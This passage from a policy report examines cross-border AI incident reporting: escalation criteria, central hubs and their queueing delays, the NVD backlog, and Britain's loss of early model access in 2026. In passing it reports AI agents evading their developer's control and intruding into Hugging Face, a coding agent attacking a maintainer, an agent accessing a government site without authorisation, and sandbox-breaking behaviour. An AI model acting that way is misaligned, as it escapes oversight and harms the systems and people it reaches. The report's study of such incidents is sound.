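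The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has worked to make reports comparable. It distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to incidents. Its common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 items for a report, such as when the event happened, who was harmed and what the AI system was doing. Seven of the items are mandatory. McGregor credits the framework with starting work on incident standards at ISO and ETSI, two standards bodies. If South Korea and France both used it, each could read the other's reports without first working out what the categories meant. But adopting the framework doesn't oblige a country to share its reports.

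The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which relies on news coverage. Its count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. Some of that rise may come from journalists paying more attention to AI. The monitor also provides little information about causes. In Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026), Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, complains that current monitoring has no "notion of causality". To add an incident to its tests, an institute needs to know why the incident happened, and it usually has to ask the developer.

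### Eight criteria for telling other countries

Governments would not want to hear about every chatbot error abroad, so someone has to decide which incidents are worth an international warning. Gomez and colleagues propose a procedure for this. They started with 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and other fields such as nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

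1. **Cause.** Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. **Scope.** Does the incident fall in an area that the participating countries have excluded, such as military use?
3. **Immediate triggers.** Did an AI system give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did someone steal the weights of a dangerous model? Did a system evade its developer's control? Any of these leads straight to escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm.
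4. **Pattern.** Is the incident one of several with a common cause, which the assessor should judge together?
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm did it cause, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Could it spread to other countries, and do they need to work together to contain it?
7. **Irreversibility.** Could it leave permanent harm beyond the country where it began?
8. **Near miss.** If there was no serious harm, did the event reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

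An assessment can lead to an escalation, which calls for an international response; an alert, which gives other countries information or offers of help; or no action. The researchers left out whether anyone intended the harm, because assessors can rarely tell at first. International health rules likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

They then applied the criteria to ten real cases.

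| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| A state-sponsored group used Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made sexualised images of people with Grok without their consent, at up to about 6,700 images an hour | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence paid for influence campaigns that used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
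| A Russian network of over 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
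| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The framework excludes the school shooting because AI did not cause it. But OpenAI allegedly did not pass on a warning it had, which is the kind of failure incident reporting is supposed to prevent. The same could happen with a user in another country, and these criteria would not prompt anyone to alert the police there.

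The cases also show how a reporting trigger can fail when the definitions or data behind it are missing. The ChatGPT case has no single event that would start the reporting period. Someone first has to decide how many distressed users are normal for a service of that size and how large an increase should count as an incident. Existing severity scales have no adequate category for psychological harm or manipulation, and no way to adjust for child victims.

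Other triggers fail because no single organisation has enough information to apply them. When a model's weights are stolen, the developer knows about the theft but can't see what the thieves do with them, and a hospital treating the thieves' victims doesn't know that a theft occurred. If the law requires a report only after harm is confirmed, the developer may never have to report the theft in time. Gomez and colleagues conclude that some events should trigger a report at once, and that reporting should be made mandatory in part because early evidence is concentrated within companies.

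Legal wording can cause delays too. Under the AI Act, a company may have to decide whether an event infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". That could take a team of lawyers several days, and the Code of Practice allows at most 15 days for the first report. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest working out measurable substitutes for such wording in advance.

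Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found the Russian influence campaigns. The campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, so even perfect data-sharing among AI companies would not have revealed them. An AI safety institute that wants to hear about such campaigns needs contacts outside the AI industry as well as inside it.

The July escape happened after Gomez and colleagues published the framework, so it is a good further case to check the framework against. AI was the cause, the test was not military, and the agents had evaded their developer's control, so the escape would have warranted immediate escalation under the third criterion. But Hugging Face apparently did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July. Applying the rule would have led to the right decision, but nobody had the facts to apply it until about six days after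 the intrusion ended.

The ten-case exercise is weak evidence that the framework would work in a crisis. The researchers chose the cases and applied their own criteria. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently, and recommend exercises with governments and companies. Nobody knows the correct result for each case, so the split of five, two and three doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers also worked from public accounts written after the events, while an official on duty would have an incomplete report and perhaps an hour to decide. The exercise is stronger evidence of gaps in the laws, because one clear example is enough to show that a rule would miss something.

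### A proposal for distributed infrastructure

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed a broader system in May 2026. Its report, *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, recommends "internationally-distributed" infrastructure that governments, multilateral bodies and the leading AI companies would use to jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the report organises the proposal into six pillars. The Future Society's wider programme, described in its *International AI Governance*, calls for common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning systems and coordinated response.

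Under a distributed system, each country would keep its own capacity to handle incidents and link it to those of other countries. According to Gomez and colleagues, The Future Society distinguishes three levels of severity. An AI incident is limited and recoverable, an emergency moves faster and needs immediate national or even international action, and a crisis causes large-scale harm, often across borders. Ideally, warnings should reach other countries during an incident or emergency, while they can still prevent a crisis.

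Caio Machado of The Future Society co-wrote the May report and helped conceive the escalation framework, so the agreement between the proposal and the framework on the need for common definitions and early warnings counts as roughly one opinion. An earlier report from The Future Society (2026), on a closed-door session at a conference in Athens, had also called for stronger institutions to detect, investigate and learn from incidents.

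In October 2026 The Future Society followed up with two articles on how governments can stop moderate incidents from becoming crises. The organization argues that governments need to be able to detect and respond to incidents quickly at home, and that they need dedicated channels for sharing warnings and prevention advice with other countries. The contact points and escalation criteria that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend could provide those channels. Quick detection is harder because it depends on access to evidence that companies mostly hold.

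The events of 2026 suggest that detecting incidents is a more urgent need than a dedicated channel between governments for reporting them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI noticed the problem about six days after the intrusion ended, then told the Commission within two days. A dedicated channel could have shortened that two-day delay. In the RubyGems case, about four months passed between the agents' activity in May and the researchers' account in September, and governments could not warn each other until someone noticed what the agents had done.

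## When does a central hub become a bottleneck?

A hub can help warnings about an incident reach other institutes faster, because the sender writes one report and the hub's staff know who needs it. But all the reports then wait in the same queue. When reports arrive almost as fast as the staff can handle them and have no other route to the members, the hub becomes a bottleneck, and its limited capacity sets the speed of the whole system.

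### What a hub saves

If all *n* members link directly to each other, the number of links is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which grows much faster than the membership. A separate hub needs only one link per member.

| Members | Direct links | Links to a separate hub |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |
| 30 | 435 | 30 |

Going from 10 members to 20 doubles the number of links to a hub but more than quadruples the number of direct links needed to connect every pair of members. An institute joining a group of 20 needs 20 direct links, or one link to the hub.

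The saving is smaller in practice, though, because not every pair of institutes needs its own link. Much of the work of a link is also in negotiating its terms, and ten institutes with a multilateral agreement could write to one another directly without 45 negotiations.

A hub's staff can also notice patterns that no member could see alone. Suppose five institutes each receive two reports of AI agents breaking into hospital booking systems, and each institute raises an alarm only after five reports. None of them would raise one, but a hub that received all ten reports would be well past the threshold.

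The ten reports together are also much harder to explain as coincidence. Suppose each institute normally receives two such reports every five months, and that the incidents are independent. The chance that an institute gets two or more in a given month is about 6%, so each could reasonably dismiss its two reports as coincidence. The five institutes together would expect two reports a month, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000.

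To get this benefit, the hub's staff have to count incidents rather than reports. If all five institutes report the same two break-ins, the hub has ten reports but only two incidents. The staff also need to recognise when differently worded reports describe the same pattern, which is easier if everyone uses a common reporting framework like the OECD's. The alarm threshold also has to rise with the membership. With thirty institutes, the staff would expect 12 such reports in an ordinary month, so a threshold of five would set off the alarm almost every month.

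Members could pool their reports without a hub by sending each one to everybody. Each institute would then have all ten reports, but five teams would have to sort them and remove the same duplicates, whereas a hub would do that work once. For institutes with few staff, avoiding this repeated work may matter more than needing fewer links.

### How long a report waits

A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of the delay. Let λ be the average number of reports that arrive at the hub each day, and μ the number its staff could handle in a day if they always had work. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time a report spends at the hub, including the review itself, is

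1/(μ − λ) days.

The table gives the results for a hub that can handle ten reports a day.

| Arrivals a day | Mean time at the hub | Mean number of reports at the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | Keeps rising | Grows by 2 a day |

Going from 8 arrivals to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the delay four times as long, because reports arrive unevenly. Reviewers who are idle on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon, and a hub near capacity has very little spare time to clear a queue.

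If more than ten reports arrive a day, the queue keeps growing. At 12 a day, about 60 reports are waiting after 30 days, and a new one waits six days. After 60 days, the wait is twelve days.

The model assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, that a single reviewer, or a team working as one, takes them in order, and that most reviews are short while a few are very long. Real hubs depart from all these assumptions to some extent. If every review took the same time, for example, the mean time at 9.5 arrivals a day would be about 1.05 days instead of 2, but the delay would still climb steeply as arrivals approached capacity.

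A hub can also be slow when it receives few findings, if each one takes a long time to assess. Suppose its experts need two days per finding (μ = 0.5 per day) and four findings arrive every ten days (λ = 0.4 per day). The experts are busy 80% of the time, like the staff who receive eight reports a day and can handle ten, but the mean time at the hub is ten days instead of half a day. AI safety institutes may be closer to this case, because checking a dangerous test result may require reading long transcripts or repeating part of the test.

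Delays get worse in a crisis because the reports are no longer independent. If a newly released model starts breaking into hospital systems, several institutes will report it at the same time. Suppose a hub that normally gets eight reports a day, and can handle ten, receives 50 extra in one morning. A report that arrives just after them waits about five days. Because the hub has spare capacity for only two reports a day, it needs 25 days to clear the backlog, longer than the three weeks UK AISI had to warn Singapore about the power-station flaw in the earlier example. The real delay would probably be longer, since ministers would be asking the same staff for briefings.

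### Five conditions that create a bottleneck

A hub most obviously becomes a bottleneck when reports arrive almost as fast as it can review them. Triage helps by having staff sort reports by urgency and handle the urgent ones first. Suppose that one of the 9.5 daily reports is urgent and that reviewers stop other work when it arrives. Under the same assumptions as before, urgent reports spend an average of about 0.11 days at the hub, while the others spend 2.2 days, compared with 2 days without triage.

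That is a small drawback while the hub is keeping up. If total arrivals rise to 12 a day, urgent reports still take 0.11 days, but the backlog of other reports grows without limit and the hub will never review many of them. Triage also relies on a quick first judgement. If a tired official files institute A's router trick as routine, it waits longer than it would have in a plain queue.

If a hub reviews every item manually, it can handle only as much as its trained staff can review. The hub could forward some material automatically, such as test software and results that are already public, and keep its reviewers for findings that need judgement. Some mistakes would then go out under the hub's name, and members might trust them more than if they came from an unfamiliar source.

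Even when there is no queue, reports can be late if the hub has to seek each originator's consent for each item, as originator control normally requires. Suppose a finding contains material from three originators, each of whom takes two days on average to reply. The hub waits about 3.7 days on average for the slowest reply, if the replies are independent and their timing varies as much as the review times in the model. Standing consent, given in advance as in the power-station example, removes this wait, but originators can then no longer refuse a particular recipient, and a nervous developer may react by telling the institutes less.

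These delays would matter less if the sender could bypass the hub. With parallel direct notice, A sends B, C and D a short alert about the router trick at the same time as it sends the full finding to the hub. B, C and D can then start protecting people while the hub checks the details. But nobody has verified the alert, more copies could leak, and a careless recipient may count the hub's later report as a second incident.

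Direct notice also moves some of the queue to the members, who have to assess the alerts themselves. In a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery, reported in Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026), security teams that received findings from five or more sources were nearly twice as likely as those with one or two to close some without fully verifying them. Among the teams that skipped full checks, 57% said that at least three in four of the findings they did check were real. The survey covered company teams dealing with software flaws, but a small institute that gets separate alerts from nine partners could easily have the same problem.

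Finally, the staff may have other duties. A team that could handle ten reports a day but spends a fifth of its time on other work can handle only eight. If 7.5 reports arrive each day, the mean time a report spends at the hub rises from 0.4 days to 2. The hub can avoid this by reserving staff for the reports, which means paying them even on days when few arrive. A manager who sees idle reviewers will want to give them other work, but their idle time keeps the queue short.

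### How the US vulnerability database fell behind

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a hub in which most of these conditions occurred together. NIST, the agency that contains CAISI, runs it for anyone who has to keep software secure. A newly disclosed software flaw usually gets an identifier in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and the NVD automatically copies the record within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record by scoring the flaw's severity, classifying its cause and listing the affected products in a format that software can read. A hospital's security software can use that list to check whether the hospital has any of the products.

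In February 2024 the enrichment almost stopped, although new records kept appearing. Department of Commerce OIG's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), a report by the internal watchdog of NIST's parent department, traces this to a lapsed contract with the outside company that employed the analysts. NIST had known since July 2022 that the company could not compete for the renewal, because a larger firm had bought it and only small businesses were eligible. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had also stopped paying its share, which covered about half of the NVD's funding in the 2023 financial year. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 but did not have a fully trained team until November.

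NIST said publicly that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The Department of Commerce OIG calculated that to do so, NIST would have had to process about 6,200 flaws a month, when it had never processed more than 5,000. NIST also slowed the analysts down by giving them other jobs, such as answering emails and supporting a separate programme. But the OIG estimated that even a fully trained team that did nothing but enrichment could have handled only about 5,300 a month, too few to meet the deadline. The backlog grew from around 13,000 flaws at the start of June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

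Much of the analysts' work was manual. Severity scores and product lists together took about 80% of their time. Software makers sometimes supplied their own product lists, but often in the wrong format, so analysts had to rewrite them. Anyone who wanted to correct NIST's dictionary of product names had to send an email, which an analyst then processed by hand.

It is less clear that all this checking was worthwhile. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations that submitted flaws included a severity score, yet NIST still scored some of the same flaws itself because, its officials said, the submitters might be biased. The watchdog saw no evidence of bias, and when it had two of its own specialists score each of 69 flaws, their scores matched for only 8. NIST replied that its analysts have months of training and that it double-checks every score. Double-checking may well make the scores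 more consistent, but it also takes up capacity. The staff of a hub for AI safety institutes would likewise have to choose whether to regrade test results that members had already graded.

NIST accepted all of the watchdog's recommendations but called the report unfair and incomplete. Its lawyers said the law requires NIST to score flaws in open-source software. They also wanted the report to mention that the backlog coincided with a surge in flaws that came with the rise of AI. The surge made recovery harder, but the backlog began when the analysts' contract ran out, which cut the hub's capacity to almost nothing.

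### A second route around the queue

In May 2024 CISA started its own enrichment programme, which gave users another source of severity scores. According to NIST, the NVD began displaying these scores next to its own that July. The effect was visible by 21 September 2024. The security company VulnCheck (2024) found that by then NIST had still not fully analysed 72.4% of the 25,357 flaws added since the slowdown began, but 85.9% had a severity score from at least one source.

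The second route had drawbacks. The Department of Commerce OIG counted at least 21,000 cases in which both agencies did the same piece of enrichment, which cost NIST about $200,000. The agencies used the same contractor and did not coordinate. NIST's analysts also could not use CISA's work to finish their own entries until March 2025, because the internal system required them to fill in every field and would have credited NIST with the result. CISA stopped making product lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long, which left NIST, with its backlog, as the only government source for them.

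The episode supports giving institutes a route around a hub, if the information on both routes is clearly labelled and the work is divided between them. It can't show how much delay requiring consent for each item would add, because CVE records are already public.

### Triage and the surge of 2026

NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) puts the number of new flaws that year at 48,150. New flaws outnumbered enriched ones, so the NVD fell further behind even in its most productive year. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

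On the same day, NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw and began prioritizing certain groups, including flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in critical software. The rest still appear in the database, labeled "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich one of these, which it will do "as resources allow". NIST aims to enrich flaws that attackers are already using within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It also prioritized these flaws under the old system, but without a deadline. When the watchdog checked 226 of them against a one-weekday standard, 34% had taken longer.

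NIST dealt with its old backlog by moving about 29,000 older flaws to "Not Scheduled", according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). This shortened the queue, but the flaws remained unanalysed.

The labels also confused people who follow the database closely. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, recorded that the "Not Scheduled" total fell from 123,755 to 46,788 in about three weeks, and asked where the other 76,967 flaws had gone. NIST had announced that it would move a large group of flaws in batches to a category called "Modified After Enrichment", which Jericho left out of the comparison. Several of the drops were almost 20,000 records each, so these moves probably explain most of the change. The flaws in that group had already been analysed, but their records had since changed, and NIST will look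 at them again only if it learns of an important change.

Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, examined how the new system worked between 15 April and 15 June 2026:

| Flaws published in the two months | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 13,441 |
| Given priority by NIST | 8,342 |
| Given priority and analysed | 6,759 |
| Given priority and still waiting | 1,583 |

NIST had therefore analysed about four in five of the flaws it selected. The median time to analysis fell from over ten days for January to under four for May and under two for June. Bos points out that these medians leave out flaws that are still waiting, which makes the recent months look better than they were. (The analysis comes from a company that sells enrichment, so it has an interest in the NVD's shortcomings.)

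The same figures suggest that NIST set its priorities too broadly. It prioritized about 135 flaws a day, more than the 115 a day it handled in 2025. Triage prevents delays to urgent items only if the staff can handle all of them.

Arrivals have since risen much further. The NVD received nearly 17,500 new flaws in October 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *Patchpocalypse* (2026). That is about 565 a day. If NIST still prioritized the same share as in the spring, its analysts would have to process about 350 a day, three times their 2025 pace.

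Forecasters underestimated this surge, which matters when deciding how many reviewers a hub needs. In June, FIRST, the association of cyber response teams, expected about 66,000 new flaws for the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the count had passed 67,000 by 18 September and that a newer forecast put the year's total at 96,000. By mid-November the count was about 100,000. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. A hub that needs six months to train new analysts, as NIST did in 2024, can't keep up with a surge like this by hiring.

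Most of the new flaws never lead to an attack, which is the best argument for strict triage. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck's estimate that attackers use about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has stayed stable. CISA's list of flaws in use is shorter, and the number of new entries rose only from 245 in 2025 to 283 in about the first ten months of 2026. A team that could handle 115 flaws a day could handle all of these.

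But a flaw gets onto such a list only after someone has used it. Clubic reports that the first attempt to exploit a set of flaws in a supermarket refrigerator controller came 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the NVD. Even a one-day target would have been too slow for a shop relying on NIST's analysis. This is a reason for AI safety institutes to sort findings by how much harm they could do, without waiting for evidence of actual harm.

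CISA wants to reduce the hub's workload by getting better records from submitters. Its September 2026 plan lists possible measures of quality but sets no targets or deadlines. NIST is trying to increase its own capacity. In August, it said in *Shaping the NVD for the Future* that it was working on V-etalon, an AI tool to help with enrichment, and asked the public how to modernise the database. The following month, it presented early results from a system of AI agents, according to its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026).

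If the tools work, the NVD's capacity might no longer depend on how many analysts it has. The tools would also have to catch false reports, which AI has made much easier to produce. The security company JFrog examined 55 reported flaws from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them, all of which had reached the official database (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). A hub for AI incidents that forwarded reports without checking them could send similar false reports to ten governments at once.

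## What happens when a central point fails, leaks or is shut off?

A report delayed in a hub's queue can still arrive if the staff get to it. If the hub closes, its members lose the route between them, any records that only the hub kept, and the work its staff did, such as noticing that five institutes had reported the same break-in. The institutes can still test models, but they have no agreed way to share new findings. If a government or a developer instead cuts an institute off from new models, the routes between institutes stay open, but that institute has fewer findings to share.

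### When one institute drops out

If ten institutes each have a direct link to every other, there are 45 links. If one institute drops out, its nine links are lost, but the other nine institutes can still reach each other through the remaining 36. If one of the ten instead acts as a hub for the rest, there are only nine links, and all of them are lost if the hub drops out.

If any of the ten members other than the hub drops out, the remaining nine can still reach each other through the hub. Suppose exactly one member drops out, and each is equally likely to do so. With a hub, there is a nine in ten chance that all 36 pairs of remaining members can still communicate and a one in ten chance that none can, for an average of 32.4 pairs. With direct links between all members, all 36 pairs can still communicate whichever member drops out.

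The hub looks only 10% worse on that average, but the average doesn't account for when the loss occurs. A cyberattack or political dispute that closes the hub is also likely to give members something urgent to tell each other. Their staff could still phone each other, but they would first have to work out whom to call and what they were allowed to say, which the hub's rules had previously settled.

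### Two hubs with one funder

A second hub could greatly reduce outages if the two hubs fail independently. If each is down 1% of the time, or about 3.7 days a year, both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or about 53 minutes a year.

Suppose that half of each hub's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a budget dispute in the government that funds both. Both are then down about 0.5% of the time, or 1.8 days a year, which is 50 times as long as if they failed independently. If all the downtime has a shared cause, the second hub provides no backup. Two hubs in different cities can still have the same funder, cloud company or legal jurisdiction, so a group that wants a real backup has to check for each of these.

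### More recipients, more leaks

A leak is a different kind of failure because the system can keep working normally while it happens. Suppose nine institutes receive a finding and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

A hub doesn't reduce this risk if every member gets the finding anyway. A separate hub slightly increases it, to about 18%, because the hub is a tenth recipient. Limiting the number of recipients helps more. If only three institutes need the finding, sending it to them directly carries a risk of about 6%, or 8% through a separate hub. (The 2% is only an illustration. If all the institutes used the same insecure email software, their leaks would not be independent, and one attack could expose all the copies.)

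The bigger difference is how much a single breach exposes. Suppose each of ten institutes shares 20 findings a year, and each finding goes to two other institutes. At the end of the year, an institute holds an average of 60 shared findings, 20 of its own and 40 from others, while a hub that stores everything holds all 200. A breach at one institute therefore exposes about 30% of the shared findings, compared with all of them at the hub. An intruder at the institute may also find material that the institute never shared. If every institute received every finding, though, a breach at any of them would expose as many shared findings as a breach at the hub.

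The hub can limit the damage from a breach by deleting findings once it has delivered them. If it kept each one for a week, it would usually hold about four findings. It could also relay encrypted messages that its staff can't read, so a breach would reveal only who had written to whom. Either choice makes it harder for staff to notice patterns across reports, and noticing those patterns is one of the main reasons to have a hub.

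### How Britain lost early access in autumn 2026

Although UK AISI is not a hub, other governments look to it for findings about unreleased models, which developers give it under voluntary agreements. In autumn 2026 the US administration interrupted part of that supply.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations, without giving it to UK AISI |
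| Around the same time | UK AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US has tested them |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the request to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that Washington has dropped the request |
| 12 October | Narayan announces that UK AISI is testing the latest models |

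Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, which missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not explain why. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody had confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Official influence is likely, because Anthropic said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. But Anthropic had not singled out the British institute, since no organisation outside the US received Mythos 5.1.

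According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the White House's request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a reasonable concern if a model can find flaws in software that American agencies use. But British hospitals and power companies use much of the same software, so any American head start delays them in learning what to fix.

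The official called this the policy for every new frontier model, but only weeks earlier UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both can be true if American testers saw Astra first, since the policy would then set the order of testing without banning British tests. That order could still prevent the second tester from testing a model before release if the developer releases it as soon as the first tester finishes.

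Accounts differ on how many countries the policy covered. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes a block on all testing bodies outside the US, while the reports based on Politico mention only UK AISI. The narrower account is closer to the original reporting. Whether the policy covered other institutes made little difference to most of them, because they had little early access to lose.

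Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is publicly known to have missed. The request may also have kept the institute from testing the three models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched two days before Politico's story, but ministers have not said whether it did. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British officials played down the effect. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that it could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". He gave Astra as an example, but he wrote before the request became public.

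### What Washington agreed to

Neither government has published the terms of the reversal. The Business Times describes it as letting American developers give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, which allows sharing but does not require it. The Telegraph's report covered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

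The public accounts don't mention a minimum testing period, an end date or any other country's institute. They also don't make clear whether American testers still go first, though the June executive order that gives the US government the first preview suggests that they do.

Britain got its access back through diplomacy, a kind of help Kenya's institute could not count on. NDTV Profit reports that The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and The Tribune quotes Narayan on talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

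Since then, access seems to have worked. UK AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and two earlier OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't get those versions, so OpenAI was again giving the institute more access than the public has, whether or not the tests came before the release.

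### What other countries lost

The interruption lasted 40 days if it began with the release of Mythos 5.1, or 17 days if it began with Politico's story. During that time UK AISI could not produce its own findings on Mythos 5.1, so it had none to share with its partners. No government has publicly named a warning it missed as a result.

Australia, whose new institute had signed its agreement with UK AISI in May, had particular reason to want British findings. In the week of Politico's story, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government website without authorisation. British tests of a different company's model could have helped Australian officials judge how likely another such incident was, though they would not have explained this one.

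Britain's partners probably lost less than Britain did. Even with full access, UK AISI would have needed the developer's consent to tell Australia about an unreleased model, and its joint reports with the American institute had come out only after release. The partners mostly lost a later, independent check. Without it, they depended on what Anthropic and the American organisations with access chose to tell them. CAISI was a poor substitute because it had stopped publishing reports on particular models by then.

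### The export controls of June

The American export controls of June 2026 cut off far more people. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Department of Commerce required the company to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person. RUSI attributes the order to concern about technologies essential to national security and to a dispute over a jailbreak. A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to the Westminster Brief transcript.

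Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, notes that lawyers saw this as the first use of export controls on a live AI service. According to Minval Politika, the European Commission objected that security was a shared concern and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

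June and September affected the institutes in nearly opposite ways. UK AISI had tested both models before the June order, so it still had results to share while they were off. Institutes without early access usually test through ordinary customer accounts, which stopped working. In September, ordinary accounts for released models kept working, but UK AISI lost the early access that set it apart. An institute that plans for losing only one kind of access could be unprepared for losing the other.

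### Why more links would not have helped

Even if all ten members of the Network had been directly linked in September 2026, with secure connections and perfect rules for sharing, the nine institutes outside the US would not have had Mythos 5.1, so they would have had no test results for it to share with each other. A hub would have had nothing to relay either. The failure was at the source of the information, and no arrangement of links among institutes can fix that.

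The link between London and Washington still existed, and CAISI may have had findings about the model. But CAISI is part of the US government, which had asked developers to wait, and it was unlikely to share detailed results while the White House was trying to keep the model from British testers.

Only another source would have helped, and there are few. Open-weight models can't disappear in the same way, since an institute can keep a copy on its own computers, although the best of them are some months behind the best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". But they also point out that the US has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it persuaded its allies to do the same, their main supply and their fallback would both depend on Washington, just as two hubs with the same funder both depend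 on that funder.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to agree on access guarantees rather than leave access to commercial contracts. A guarantee would make it politically harder to cut an ally off, but a government could still break it in what it saw as an emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the US has its own reason for restraint, because unexplained limits on AI could lead allies to duplicate American work. Europe similarly paid for Galileo, a rival to GPS, because the US might deny other countries the GPS signal.

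Incident reports could give Britain a source of information that depends less on early access. Narayan has announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If Parliament passes them, the government would receive some information by law. But these reports would describe what had already gone wrong, so they could not replace tests that find dangers beforehand.

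### The CVE catalogue's narrow escape

In April 2025 the CVE catalogue, a hub for information about software flaws, came within a day of losing its funding. Software makers, security companies and hospitals use its numbers to be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the catalogue under a contract that CISA pays for. On 15 April a MITRE vice president, Yosry Barsoum, warned the catalogue's board in a letter that the contract would expire the next day. Overnight, CISA extended it by 11 months.

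The catalogue would have survived a lapse. MITRE said the old records would remain available on the code-sharing site GitHub, and many companies had their own copies. New numbers would also have continued for a while, because several hundred organisations are allowed to assign them from blocks reserved in advance. The security company VulnCheck had set aside 1,000 for 2025 in case the central service stopped. Once the reserves ran out, nobody would have had the authority to issue more. Two companies might then have given the same flaw different names, and a hospital that had fixed it under one name could have wasted days looking for the other.

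This would have been a more basic failure than the backlog at the National Vulnerability Database. During the backlog, hospitals could still identify a new flaw by its CVE number. If the CVE catalogue had stopped, the database would have had no new records to analyse.

The scare drew attention to three alternatives:

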